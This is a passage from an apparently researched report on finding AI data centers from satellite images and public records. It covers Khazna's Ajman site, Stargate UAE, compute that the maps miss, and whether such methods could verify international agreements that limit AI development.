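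The international comparison is much more certain. Colossus 2, the xAI site near Memphis, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, and would still have eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its interval. All the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026 would have only about 60% of Colossus 2's computing power, so no undiscovered site using those chips could match it. Much of the gap is due to the chips. Horinger has 18% as much IT power as Colossus 2, based on the 946 MW that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 in early November, but only 7% as much computing power.

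### Gulf records and Khazna's Ajman site

In the Gulf, a project usually becomes public when its developer announces it. Contractors and utilities then add details. MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* (2024), for example, names the builder, Laing O'Rourke, and the architect, Proarc. A contractor listed on a stock exchange also has to report the progress of its work to investors.

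US export approvals are another kind of record. American companies need government approval to export advanced AI chips to the region, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed sales to the UAE. An approval can limit how many chips a site will receive.

Khazna's Ajman data center is the best-documented test of Gulf announcements. The Federation of American Scientists matched free satellite images to the company's statements:

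| Date | What the image shows | What Khazna said |
|---|---|---|
| October 14–15, 2024 | Outline of the site; a dark strip that became a road | It had broken ground and would open by the third quarter of 2025 |
| April 3–21, 2025 | Unfinished foundations, bare ground to the east | The steel structures were complete; the first phase was due in December 2026 |
| May 28–June 10, 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer | |
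| August 22, 2025 | Steel nearly complete; the eastern end still exposed | |
| November 13, 2025 | Significant progress on the roof | |

The first claim was accurate. The image of unfinished foundations was taken 18 days before the claim about steel, but too much of the building was missing for the company to have completed the frame in that time.

Khazna's original schedule was also inconsistent. The National's *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (2024) reports an opening by the third quarter of 2025, while the official statement also promised completion within 15 months, which would be January 2026 if counted from October 2024. The two dates agree only if Khazna was counting from about May 2024, when the first construction yards were already on the site.

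Khazna delayed the opening by more than a year in the same update that claimed the steel was finished. Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* repeats both points in one sentence. Someone who noted only the finished steel would have thought the project was going well.

The new date also applies only to the first phase, which is 30 MW according to Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a market-research profile updated on April 30, 2026. A tracker that lists Ajman at its full 100 MW of IT power from December 2026 would show more than three times the capacity due by then.

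Khazna didn't disclose the cost, but its chief executive told The National that construction costs $8 million to $12 million per megawatt on average. At that rate, 100 MW would cost $0.8–1.2 billion, or about 3 to 4.4 billion dirhams, which is consistent with the "multibillion dirhams" in the official statement. Epoch AI assumes $12 million per megawatt everywhere, which is the top of that range.

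### Stargate UAE

The largest project in the Gulf is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42. Its first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW data center for OpenAI. The directory Data Center Map still says in its entry, *Stargate UAE*, that the exact location isn't public. But Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that in April 2026, during the war that began in February, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site as a possible target. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters.

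The latest imagery-based account is older than the war. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, 2026, relies on one high-resolution image from November 16, 2025. It shows two partly built buildings and no clear evidence of others. Everything after that date comes from people with a stake in the project or from news reports:

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | ALEC, the contractor | Structures are up; mechanical and electrical work is well under way |
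| May 9, 2026 | UAE ambassador to the United States | The first advanced chips have reached the country |
| June 2026 | Officials | A first phase of 500 MW will open before the end of the year |
| August 13, 2026 | Khazna, G42's data center company | Two 100 MW buildings are enclosed, with equipment on their roofs |
| Autumn 2026 | El Colombiano, a newspaper | The 200 MW first phase is almost finished |

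ALEC made its statement to the Dubai Financial Market, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*, so it deserves somewhat more trust than a press interview. In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the ambassador doesn't say that the chips are at this site. The 500 MW figure in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) conflicts with all the other figures. The two Khazna buildings described in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) total 200 MW, the same as the first phase in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. An image from 2026 could show whether a third building exists.

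Epoch AI forecasts that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will open on December 1, 2026, based on a comparison with Ajman. In November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's, which had been under construction for 13 months. But Abu Dhabi was being built faster. It had reached that stage five months after land clearing began, while Ajman had taken seven to ten months. Epoch AI concluded that the two sites would finish at the same time. Another delay by Khazna at Ajman would undermine this forecast.

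The later projection depends on export policy. Epoch AI estimates 253,000 H100-equivalents in the first 200 MW, or about 100,000 chips as fast as the B200. G42 or Oracle can reportedly buy that many each year under US export agreements. The other 800 MW, which Epoch AI expects by January 2028, would add nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or some 700,000 chips at the B200's speed. That is seven years of the allowance, so meeting the projection would take much faster chips or a larger allowance, and probably both.

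The rest of the campus may not appear on a map as a single site. Reuters' sources say that the UAE is now likely to spread the remaining capacity across the country and that officials are considering underground buildings. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

### Restricted images and hidden equipment

The same war made it harder to check any of this by satellite. AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) reports that Planet Labs, a major American operator, first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by two weeks. In April, at the US government's request, the company stopped routine publication of images taken since March 9. The restricted area included the Gulf states. Vantor also announced major restrictions.

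Planet restored its Middle East images in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). By November, Washington was again pressing companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, according to a New York Times report cited in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). These limits may be why Epoch AI's picture of Stargate UAE is a year old.

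American law applies to satellite operators based in the United States, so it doesn't cover European satellites. Sentinel-2's free 10-metre images, which the Federation used for Ajman, would show whether a third large building had gone up in Abu Dhabi, but not the cooling units on its roof.

Analysts can learn less from a sharp image in the Gulf than in Texas, because operators in hot, dry countries may put substations indoors to control the temperature, leaving no transformers to count. The Federation's images of Ajman show a white-roofed power station belonging to the utility EtihadWE beside the site. The utility's chief executive attended the project's launch, according to Khazna's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024). Both details suggest that EtihadWE will supply the site's electricity, but the station may also serve the housing development nearby.

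Heat also makes the cooling model harder to apply. Fans that don't evaporate water can't cool a liquid below the air temperature. If the liquid comes back from the servers at 50°C, it is 30 degrees warmer than the air on a 20°C day but only 5 degrees warmer on a 45°C day, so the same fans remove roughly a sixth as much heat on the hotter day. A Gulf site needs chillers, evaporation or far more fans to handle the same load as a site in Wisconsin, and evaporation works less well on the humid coast. Epoch AI lists the cooling type of Stargate UAE as unknown, and its 200 MW figure for the site matches the capacity the developers announced.

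A contractor's accounts alone can reveal little about data centers in Saudi Arabia, which the Federation also counts among the less transparent countries. ALEC reported that 12% of its 30.4 billion dirhams of outstanding work at the end of 2025, or about $1 billion, was in Saudi Arabia. To map a data center from that figure, an analyst would need a project name and a location.

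## Which AI computing capacity do these methods miss?

Records are easier to get in the United States than in China or the Gulf, but analysts miss a lot of US computing capacity too. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that it had located about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%.

The 99 sites on its map have 15.7 GW of IT power. If the missing chips use as much power per unit of computing speed as the mapped ones, they draw 15.7 × 54 ÷ 46, or about 18 GW. The ends of the interval give 4 GW and 37 GW. The missing chips would draw more power if they are mostly older and less efficient.

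Some of the missing chips may not be in use yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million would have been running by then if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's coverage estimate seems to assume a one-quarter delay, because it used a world total of 20.2 million for March 2026. With a two-quarter delay, the sites it tracks would have held nearly a third of the total that month instead of 26%. Slow installation therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

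### Small sites

Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The table shows how many it would take to hold all the missing capacity:

| Average IT power per site | Sites needed for 4 GW | Sites needed for 18 GW | Sites needed for 37 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 40 | 180 | 370 |
| 50 MW | 80 | 370 | 730 |
| 17 MW | 250 | 1,080 | 2,150 |

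370 sites would be less than 4% of the 9,946 data centers in Xie and colleagues' worldwide inventory, so small sites could account for the whole gap. The other causes below make that unlikely, though.

### Tenants in shared buildings

The operator of a colocation building rents space and power to several customers who bring their own servers. The customers share the cooling equipment and generators, so an image can't show who they are or how much power each one uses.

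These methods can miss a small cluster that occupies part of a building, such as xAI's on the QTS Jefferson Street campus in Atlanta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the campus began as a Sears distribution center in the 1950s and that its two data centers came to span about 1.5 million square feet (139,000 square metres). Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* (2026) lists 12,448 chips there with 17 MW of IT power, which would take up about 8% of that floor space at the average power density of American data centers. Epoch AI saw no significant change to the building in images from August 2025 and July 2026.

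The evidence came from records of a tax break. In January 2024 a Fulton County development agency approved a $700 million equipment project by X, Musk's social network, and documents the agency received listed 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment*, obtained the final agreement through a public records request. It added xAI and gave the two companies a tax discount worth an estimated $10.1 million. It remained unclear whether they would share the chips or run separate workloads.

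X had already rented space on the campus for more than a decade, so even a list of tenants would not have revealed the new AI chips. Critics of the tax break argued that X would have installed the equipment there anyway. If they were right, the companies could have chosen not to apply for the tax break, and the public might never have learned the chip count.

Larger buildings can have unknown tenants too. Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* (2026) projects 304 MW of IT power at a Utah site in the third quarter of 2027. It names Meta as the owner and user of the chips but marks both entries "speculative".

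The total capacity in colocation buildings is hard to estimate. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other owners had about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, and many of these owners probably rent space. Colocation capacity could exceed that figure because the five large companies also rent buildings.

### New chips in old halls

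Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, but little of the world's AI computing capacity is that old. Total capacity tripled in 2025, and companies added 2.7 times as much that year as in 2024. These growth rates imply that, of the 20 million H100-equivalents in place at the end of 2025, fewer than 2 million, or about 9%, were there at the end of 2023. Leaving out older data centers matters more when a company puts new chips into an old building.

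Meta (2025) describes converting existing data centers to AI use on a large scale. In late 2023 it built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each designed to use all the power available in one data center building. It then emptied five data centers that ran its ordinary services and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months, a change that an analyst watching for cleared land and new roofs would have missed. At 1.39 kW per chip, that cluster needs about 180 MW of IT power, or 36 MW per building.

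Meta has put newer, liquid-cooled chips into halls that have no liquid cooling. It places 72 Nvidia chips in two racks, next to four racks of equipment that passes their heat to the air in the hall. The chips draw about 140 kW, or 23 kW per rack when averaged over all six. A modern cloud rack draws only slightly less, at 15 to 20 kW, so comparing a hall's power with its floor area would not reveal the AI chips.

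Converting a factory is much easier to see than converting a hall that already runs ordinary servers. xAI put Colossus 1 into an existing building, but it had to add chillers, turbines and substations outside. A server hall already has most of this equipment.

Meta's 129,000 chips are less than 1% of the world's stock, but other companies also have old halls. S&P Global estimated grid power for American hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining sites at 64.4 GW in 2025. If owners converted a tenth of that to AI, a share chosen only for illustration, they would have about 4.6 GW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, or a quarter of the 18 GW gap.

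### Amazon's standard buildings

Amazon's standard building has no visible fans, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it, and analysts have to estimate its power from documents and company statements.

According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the 18 buildings open at New Carlisle average 58 MW of IT power and 45,000 H100-equivalents. Ten overlooked buildings of that size would account for about 0.6 GW, or 3% of the gap. Amazon certainly has AI capacity elsewhere, because Anthropic also rents Amazon's Trainium chips outside New Carlisle.

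An analyst could also make the opposite error and count a cloud building as an AI site, because Amazon's standard building can hold either ordinary servers or Trainium chips.

### One computer or several?

A company can link chips at several sites for one training run. Meta describes Prometheus, its Ohio cluster, as spread across several of its ordinary data center buildings, weatherproof tents and nearby colocation facilities. Meta is also adapting its software to train models across distant data centers. Microsoft calls its Fayetteville campus part of an AI "superfactory", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. A ranking of single sites can therefore understate the computing power a company could use for one model.

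Nearby sites don't necessarily work together, however. Measured AI describes xAI's three Colossus data centers as one computer, joined by thousands of miles of optical fibre. Colossus 2 and 3 face each other across a road, and Colossus 1 is about 13 km away. But *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of signal delays and mismatched chips. An analyst can measure the distance between buildings but can't see how well the network between them works. Epoch AI notes that even the buildings it lists as one data center may not be networked together.

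Customers also spread their computing over many sites. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, its largest known site, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total at 1 million or more, so New Carlisle held at most about half of its computing power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) started with the customer instead, mapping Anthropic's computing commitments to estimate the emissions they could cause. This approach can only include public deals.

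### Who has the computing power?

A map that correctly shows a site's location, power and owner can still mislead readers about who is using it. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all its capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI would keep running on Colossus 2.

Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 by June 1. The only new feature it noted in a June 15 image was a group of solar panels. Someone comparing AI companies by the chips they own would still credit SpaceX with the site's 276,000 H100-equivalents, although a competitor was using them.

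The contract also covers capacity "across" Colossus 1 and 2, according to the SpaceX share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Measured AI estimates that Anthropic has about 325,000 of the roughly 770,000 chips in the three data centers. Google contracted for another 110,000 from October 2026, so the two customers together would have 56% of the chips.

These arrangements can change much faster than buildings:

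| | Terms in May 2026 | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) | IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* |
| Total value | Nearly $45 billion over three years | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Notice to cancel | 90 days | 90 days, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

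Comparing AI companies by the data centers they own misses the capacity they rent. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They rented most of it, so a map of owners would show nearly all of it under companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Even when a map identifies the right user of a data center, that user may leave chips idle. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that, according to an internal memo, xAI was using 11% of its chips' capacity shortly before the Anthropic deal. Maps show capacity, so their figures would be the same whether the chips were idle or busy.

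### What chip sales can reveal

Analysts can look for missing capacity by comparing the chips on the map with the chips that manufacturers have sold, either worldwide or for one owner. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, assuming installation takes three months. Early in 2026, Google's six sites in Ohio, Nebraska and Iowa had about 680,000 by Epoch AI's figures. That leaves more than 3 million at other Google sites, and an analyst can subtract those already mapped to see how many are missing.

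The comparison doesn't work equally well for every gap:

| Gap in the map | Comparison with world sales | Comparison with the owner's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Google site | Shows a shortfall | Shows a shortfall |
| Missing Amazon site | Shows a shortfall | May understate the shortfall |
| Missing xAI site | Shows a shortfall | Shows nothing |
| Chips sold but not yet installed | Looks like a missing site | Looks like a missing site |
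| Chips from a maker outside the sales data | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
| Wrong user for a known site | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |

The entries for Amazon and xAI differ from Google's because Epoch AI's count of xAI's chips, and part of its count of Amazon's, comes from its own map. If Epoch AI had never learned of the Atlanta cluster, its 12,448 chips would have been missing from both the map and the xAI count.

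A shortfall also doesn't show where the missing chips are. They could be in one undiscovered 500 MW campus or in thirty rented halls, and some of the shortfall may come from errors in the sales figures.

A company's own total can be a better check when it publishes one. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW of "nameplate compute capacity" on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK. At that time, Epoch AI listed 1,286 MW of IT power for Colossus 1 and 2 together, about three quarters of SpaceX's figure if both measure the same kind of power. Epoch AI later raised its estimate for Colossus 2, bringing the combined total to 1,586 MW, or 93% of SpaceX's figure, so most of the apparent gap was at a site already on the map.

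### Which sites end up on the map

Large sites are the easiest to find, and Epoch AI's selection rules also favour new sites. The 99 sites it covers average 159 MW of IT power, nine times as much as xAI's space in Atlanta.

Most sites in the database are in the United States, and 37 are in just five states: Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa. Globaia counted three Chinese sites among the 86 in an earlier version and attributed the low number to the limits of what analysts can verify from open sources.

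Public disputes, such as the legal challenges to xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven, also produce evidence. A company that rents space in an existing building, uses grid power and asks for no tax break leaves analysts much less evidence, and its neighbours have less reason to sue.

The database is a good guide to the largest AI data centers because a gigawatt campus is hard to overlook. But the sites it lacks probably differ from the ones it has, so it gives a poor estimate of the typical size of an AI data center and of how many run on their own turbines.

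## Could these methods verify an agreement that limits AI development?

Most of the companies on today's maps announce their data centers, but a government that secretly broke an agreement to limit AI development would try to hide its own. Images and public records could show whether a declared site is roughly as large as its owner says, and would probably reveal an undeclared campus of several hundred megawatts if nobody had disguised it. They could not show what the chips at either site were computing, and a hidden site of a few megawatts would probably go undetected.

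### What researchers have proposed

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, six of which include satellite surveillance. An early one, Wasil and colleagues' *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), combines satellite images, aerial images and power monitoring with whistleblowers, financial intelligence and challenge inspections (visits to a suspect site).

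Scher and Thiergart built on that work in their 2025 catalogue, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They rate satellite images as highly feasible and ready within a year, but they have low confidence in most of their ratings. The ratings also assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Governments could soon use the images, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can tell AI sites from other data centers, so they might not show whether a site was breaking the rules.

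Some researchers would rather verify an agreement by tracking chips than by searching for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Searching for data centers is harder because developers can spread one training run over many buildings.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance largely on its own. Three use security features in the chips or in devices attached to them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The paper treats satellite images only as a "less robust" supplement, to be paired with inspections of suspect sites.

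*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that verifiers compare satellite images with each country's declarations to catch major discrepancies, and inspect any site that uses an unusual amount of electricity.

Researchers and nonprofit groups, not governments, wrote these proposals. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter AI rules, partly for fear of falling behind.

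### How small a site would matter?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if the sites are not deliberately concealed. That limit comes from the classifier test described earlier. Whether it is low enough to verify an agreement depends on what the agreement bans.

Four of the eight proposals set a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The strictest sets it at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a site would take to reach each limit if its H100s averaged 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, an assumption chosen for illustration:

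| Limit on operations | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ operations quickly would take around 100,000 H100s, and a site of that size is hard to hide. A site with 1,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a month, and its cooling equipment would look like a hotel's. The strictest proposal would therefore monitor any group of 16 or more H100s, but satellites could not find a group as small as 16.

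The amount of computing that fits into 10 MW is also growing. Epoch AI's figures for individual sites, and its power factors for Nvidia chips, give these results:

| Site or chip | H100-equivalents per 10 MW of IT power |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, China | 5,600 |
| H100 | 7,200 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 8,400 |
| Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, Utah | 11,400 |
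| B200 | 12,100 |
| Google Omaha, projected for the third quarter of 2028 | 22,900 |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that could hold 12,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 could hold about 50,000 in 2029, with no more cooling equipment outside. Anyone using images to enforce an agreement would have to find smaller and smaller sites to maintain the same limit.

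### Checking a declared site

Satellite images are most useful when a government has already declared a site, because analysts know where to look and what they should find. They can check that the buildings exist, that the cooling roughly matches the declared power and that nobody has added chillers or a substation since the last visit.

Rough estimates leave room for cheating at the largest sites. Suppose a country declares a campus of 1,000 MW that really has 1,400 MW. The difference is within Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, so it might go unnoticed. But the undeclared 400 MW would run about 190,000 B200s, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, which is 48 times the size of the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can reliably find. The owner could also replace old chips with new ones in the same building, which might change nothing outside.

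Inspectors could close this gap by counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access, with cameras to make sure no declared chip left the building.

A less intrusive method would estimate each chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. This might reveal only the chip's general area, which would help protect the owner's secrets. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, and it is unclear whether current chips are secure enough to protect the key.

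### What the chips are computing

Epoch AI considers two buildings at Meta's Eagle Mountain site almost certainly in use, because an image shows coloured traces of moving fans and cars parked at the entrances. The image would look the same whether Meta was training a banned model or answering users' questions.

Steady power use doesn't settle the matter either. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power, because a government trying to cheat could disguise the pattern. The more promising methods need equipment inside the building:

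- **Network taps** would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the work the owner declared.
- **Repeated calculations** would let inspectors rerun part of a declared job on trusted machines and check that the results match.
- **Bandwidth limits** would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. A group could still answer users but could not efficiently join a large training run.

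Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attacker. Until that changes, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers, so verification would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type and their power use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can independently verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity, so the dispute is partly about different tasks.

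Later evidence supports Heim and Pilz on the number and type of chips, which analysts still get from company statements or assumptions about sales for most sites. The two sides are now closer on power. Power estimates based on cooling equipment have often been good enough to tell a 200 MW site from a 1,000 MW one, as at Colossus 2.

The Federation also limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, so it did not claim that images could find small ones. An agreement that limits computing would depend mostly on the facts that Heim and Pilz say are missing. Heim also co-wrote the six-layer proposal, which uses images only as supporting evidence.

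### False alarms

A search for undeclared sites has to examine many legitimate buildings for each one that violates the agreement. Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, probably an undercount, is a starting point for estimating how many buildings to examine.

Suppose exactly one of them is an undeclared AI site, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both guilty and innocent sites. Among 1,325 data centers, it would wrongly flag 5% of the 1,324 innocent ones, or about 66. The last column adds a second detector, equally accurate and fully independent, and counts only the sites that both detectors flag:

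| Data centers searched | False alarms, one detector | False alarms, two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 335 (low estimate above 10 MW) | 17 | 1 |
| 1,325 (high estimate above 10 MW) | 66 | 3 |
| 9,946 (Xie and colleagues' inventory, all sizes) | 497 | 25 |
| 30,000 (high estimate above 0.1 MW) | 1,500 | 75 |

The second detector cuts false alarms by 95%, but it also lowers the chance of flagging the real site from 95% to 90%. The detectors would also be less independent than assumed in the table, because fans, warm roofs and a large electricity supply all result from the same load. A bitcoin mine could therefore set off several detectors at once.

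The table also assumes that a complete list of data centers already exists. Without one, searching the million large buildings in the earlier example at the same 95% accuracy would produce 50,000 false alarms. Even 95% is optimistic if Scher and Thiergart's doubts about images are justified.

An international agency could still afford 66 inspections, and they would be informative even if they found nothing. Suppose a country had a 10% chance beforehand of having one hidden site in the group. If inspectors visited every site the detector flagged and found nothing, that chance would fall to about 0.6%.

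That calculation works only if the detector misses sites at random. A government that knew how the detector worked would design its site to be among the 5% the detector misses.

### Ways to hide a data center

A violator could put servers in a spare hall at an existing industrial plant. An aluminium smelter or a desalination plant can use as much electricity as a large data center, so its power lines and substation would not look suspicious. Chemical plants, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. Another row of cooling units at any of these sites would attract little attention.

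Putting a data center underground hides the building, but the heat still has to come out somewhere, and the excavation takes months. Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, but according to Scher and Thiergart, those methods may not distinguish a data center from other underground projects.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. The cluster would need roughly 150 to 200 MW, which an undersea cable could supply, and seawater would cool it. But Microsoft's test capsule off Orkney drew only 240 kW, so a 150 MW cluster would need more than 600 capsules that size.

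Repairs would be harder still, because technicians could not easily reach faulty parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions grew in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour.

The construction would also be hard to hide. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skills as building large pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that underground or disguised sites on land are more likely.

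Spreading chips across many small sites would make them harder to detect. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 chips in total, but each site would need only about 7 MW of IT power, less than the 10 MW at which detection becomes reliable. Training across them would be slower and more complicated than in one building, but Scher and Thiergart expect that violators would try it if an agreement banned large training runs.

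Chip records give a rough limit on how many chips anyone could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million chips produced and subtract those that analysts can trace to an owner, or probably could, which leaves on the order of a million. That would be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each, although many of these chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has identified.

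If every new chip went straight into a monitored building, the number of hidden chips could not grow. Inspectors would then only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

### Heat, vibration and electricity records

Other kinds of evidence could help where ordinary images fail, but most of them need cooperation or a sensor close to the site.

| Evidence | What it could add | How a violator could defeat it |
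|---|---|---|
| Thermal images | A building that stays equally warm day and night | Put the site beside another source of heat |
| Vibration and sound | Pumps and fans underground | Dampen the machinery; keep sensors away |
| Utility records | A large load that barely changes | Generate power on the site; refuse to share records |
| Aerial photographs | Details a few centimetres across | Close the airspace |

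Thermal satellites can observe a site without a government's permission, but the available images may be old. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu's image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine most likely dates from 2023, about two years before the company released it. A treaty inspector would need new images of the same place at different hours.

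Vibration sensors are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country, because they have to be close to the site.

Electricity records are easier for governments to share than most intelligence, but they do not help if a site generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. As more ordinary AI data centers build their own gas plants, an off-grid site will look less suspicious.

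### The comparison with nuclear sites

The Federation of American Scientists cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's use of images as a precedent for AI. It has also published a guide to reading satellite images of nuclear sites, based on China's CFR-600 reactor.

Nuclear agreements are easier to verify in two ways. A reactor has a distinctive purpose, while the same data hall can store photographs or train a banned model. Nuclear material can also leave traces that inspectors can collect, whereas a data center's owner can remove chips or erase the chips' records.

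AI verifiers could copy the division of labour in which images help inspectors decide where to go. In nuclear agreements, a country that refuses to cooperate can also be presumed to have broken the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, so a suspicious image would have consequences even if inspectors never got in.

### Uses that don't need a treaty

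Checking permit compliance is the most proven use of these methods. Aerial photographs of xAI's turbines in Memphis demonstrated it, and satellite measurements of pollution at Southaven extended it to emissions. Residents are learning the techniques too. In February 2026, the Center for Progressive Reform and an environmental justice group in North Carolina held a public training session, *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*, on free software for collecting and processing satellite images.

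US export controls limit sales of advanced chips to many countries, and satellite images could help officials check whether a buyer's site fits its licence. A licence for 100,000 B200s implies about 209 MW of IT power. If the site had cooling for 500 MW, officials would have reason to ask what else was in it. If the cooling matched, they would still not know whether the chips were there or whether the buyer had resold them. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could let American companies sell in places where broad bans now stop them.

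The Federation cites a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that data centers will use 9 to 17% of American electricity by 2030, compared with 4 to 5% now. Images can't show where in that range demand will fall, but they do show which sites are under construction. Grid planners can use that to decide which connection requests to take seriously for the next two years or so.

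### The risks of publishing locations

A public map of AI data centers can also help an attacker choose targets, and Iran's armed forces have shown the Stargate UAE site as a possible target. Teague and colleagues note that deterrence between rival AI powers would depend on each being able to locate the other's computing capacity, so governments have both military and regulatory reasons to want such a map.

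A tracker probably adds little to the danger facing the largest sites. Their owners announce them, a gigawatt campus is visible from the air, and Texas publishes coordinates in its permit notices. A hostile state can also buy its own satellite images.

Publishing a location is riskier for a small cluster in a shared building, since even the neighbours may not know it is there. Trackers also gather facts that a saboteur would otherwise have to collect, such as which substation supplies a site and whether it has backup power. An analyst could publish only the county, or wait several months before publishing, but either would make the estimate harder for others to check.

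Satellites raise fewer privacy problems than drones. In a 30 cm satellite image, a car is a few pixels wide and a person is at most a pixel or two, while a drone that films cooling fans at close range may also record workers and number plates. Treaty inspections would be more intrusive than either. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose companies' models and data, or concentrate power in whoever runs it. They therefore propose limiting it to large-scale computing and using methods that keep that information confidential.

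Publishing the method also makes it easier to evade. Epoch AI explains on its website and in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it relies on cooling equipment, so a government planning a secret site would know to hide the fans first.
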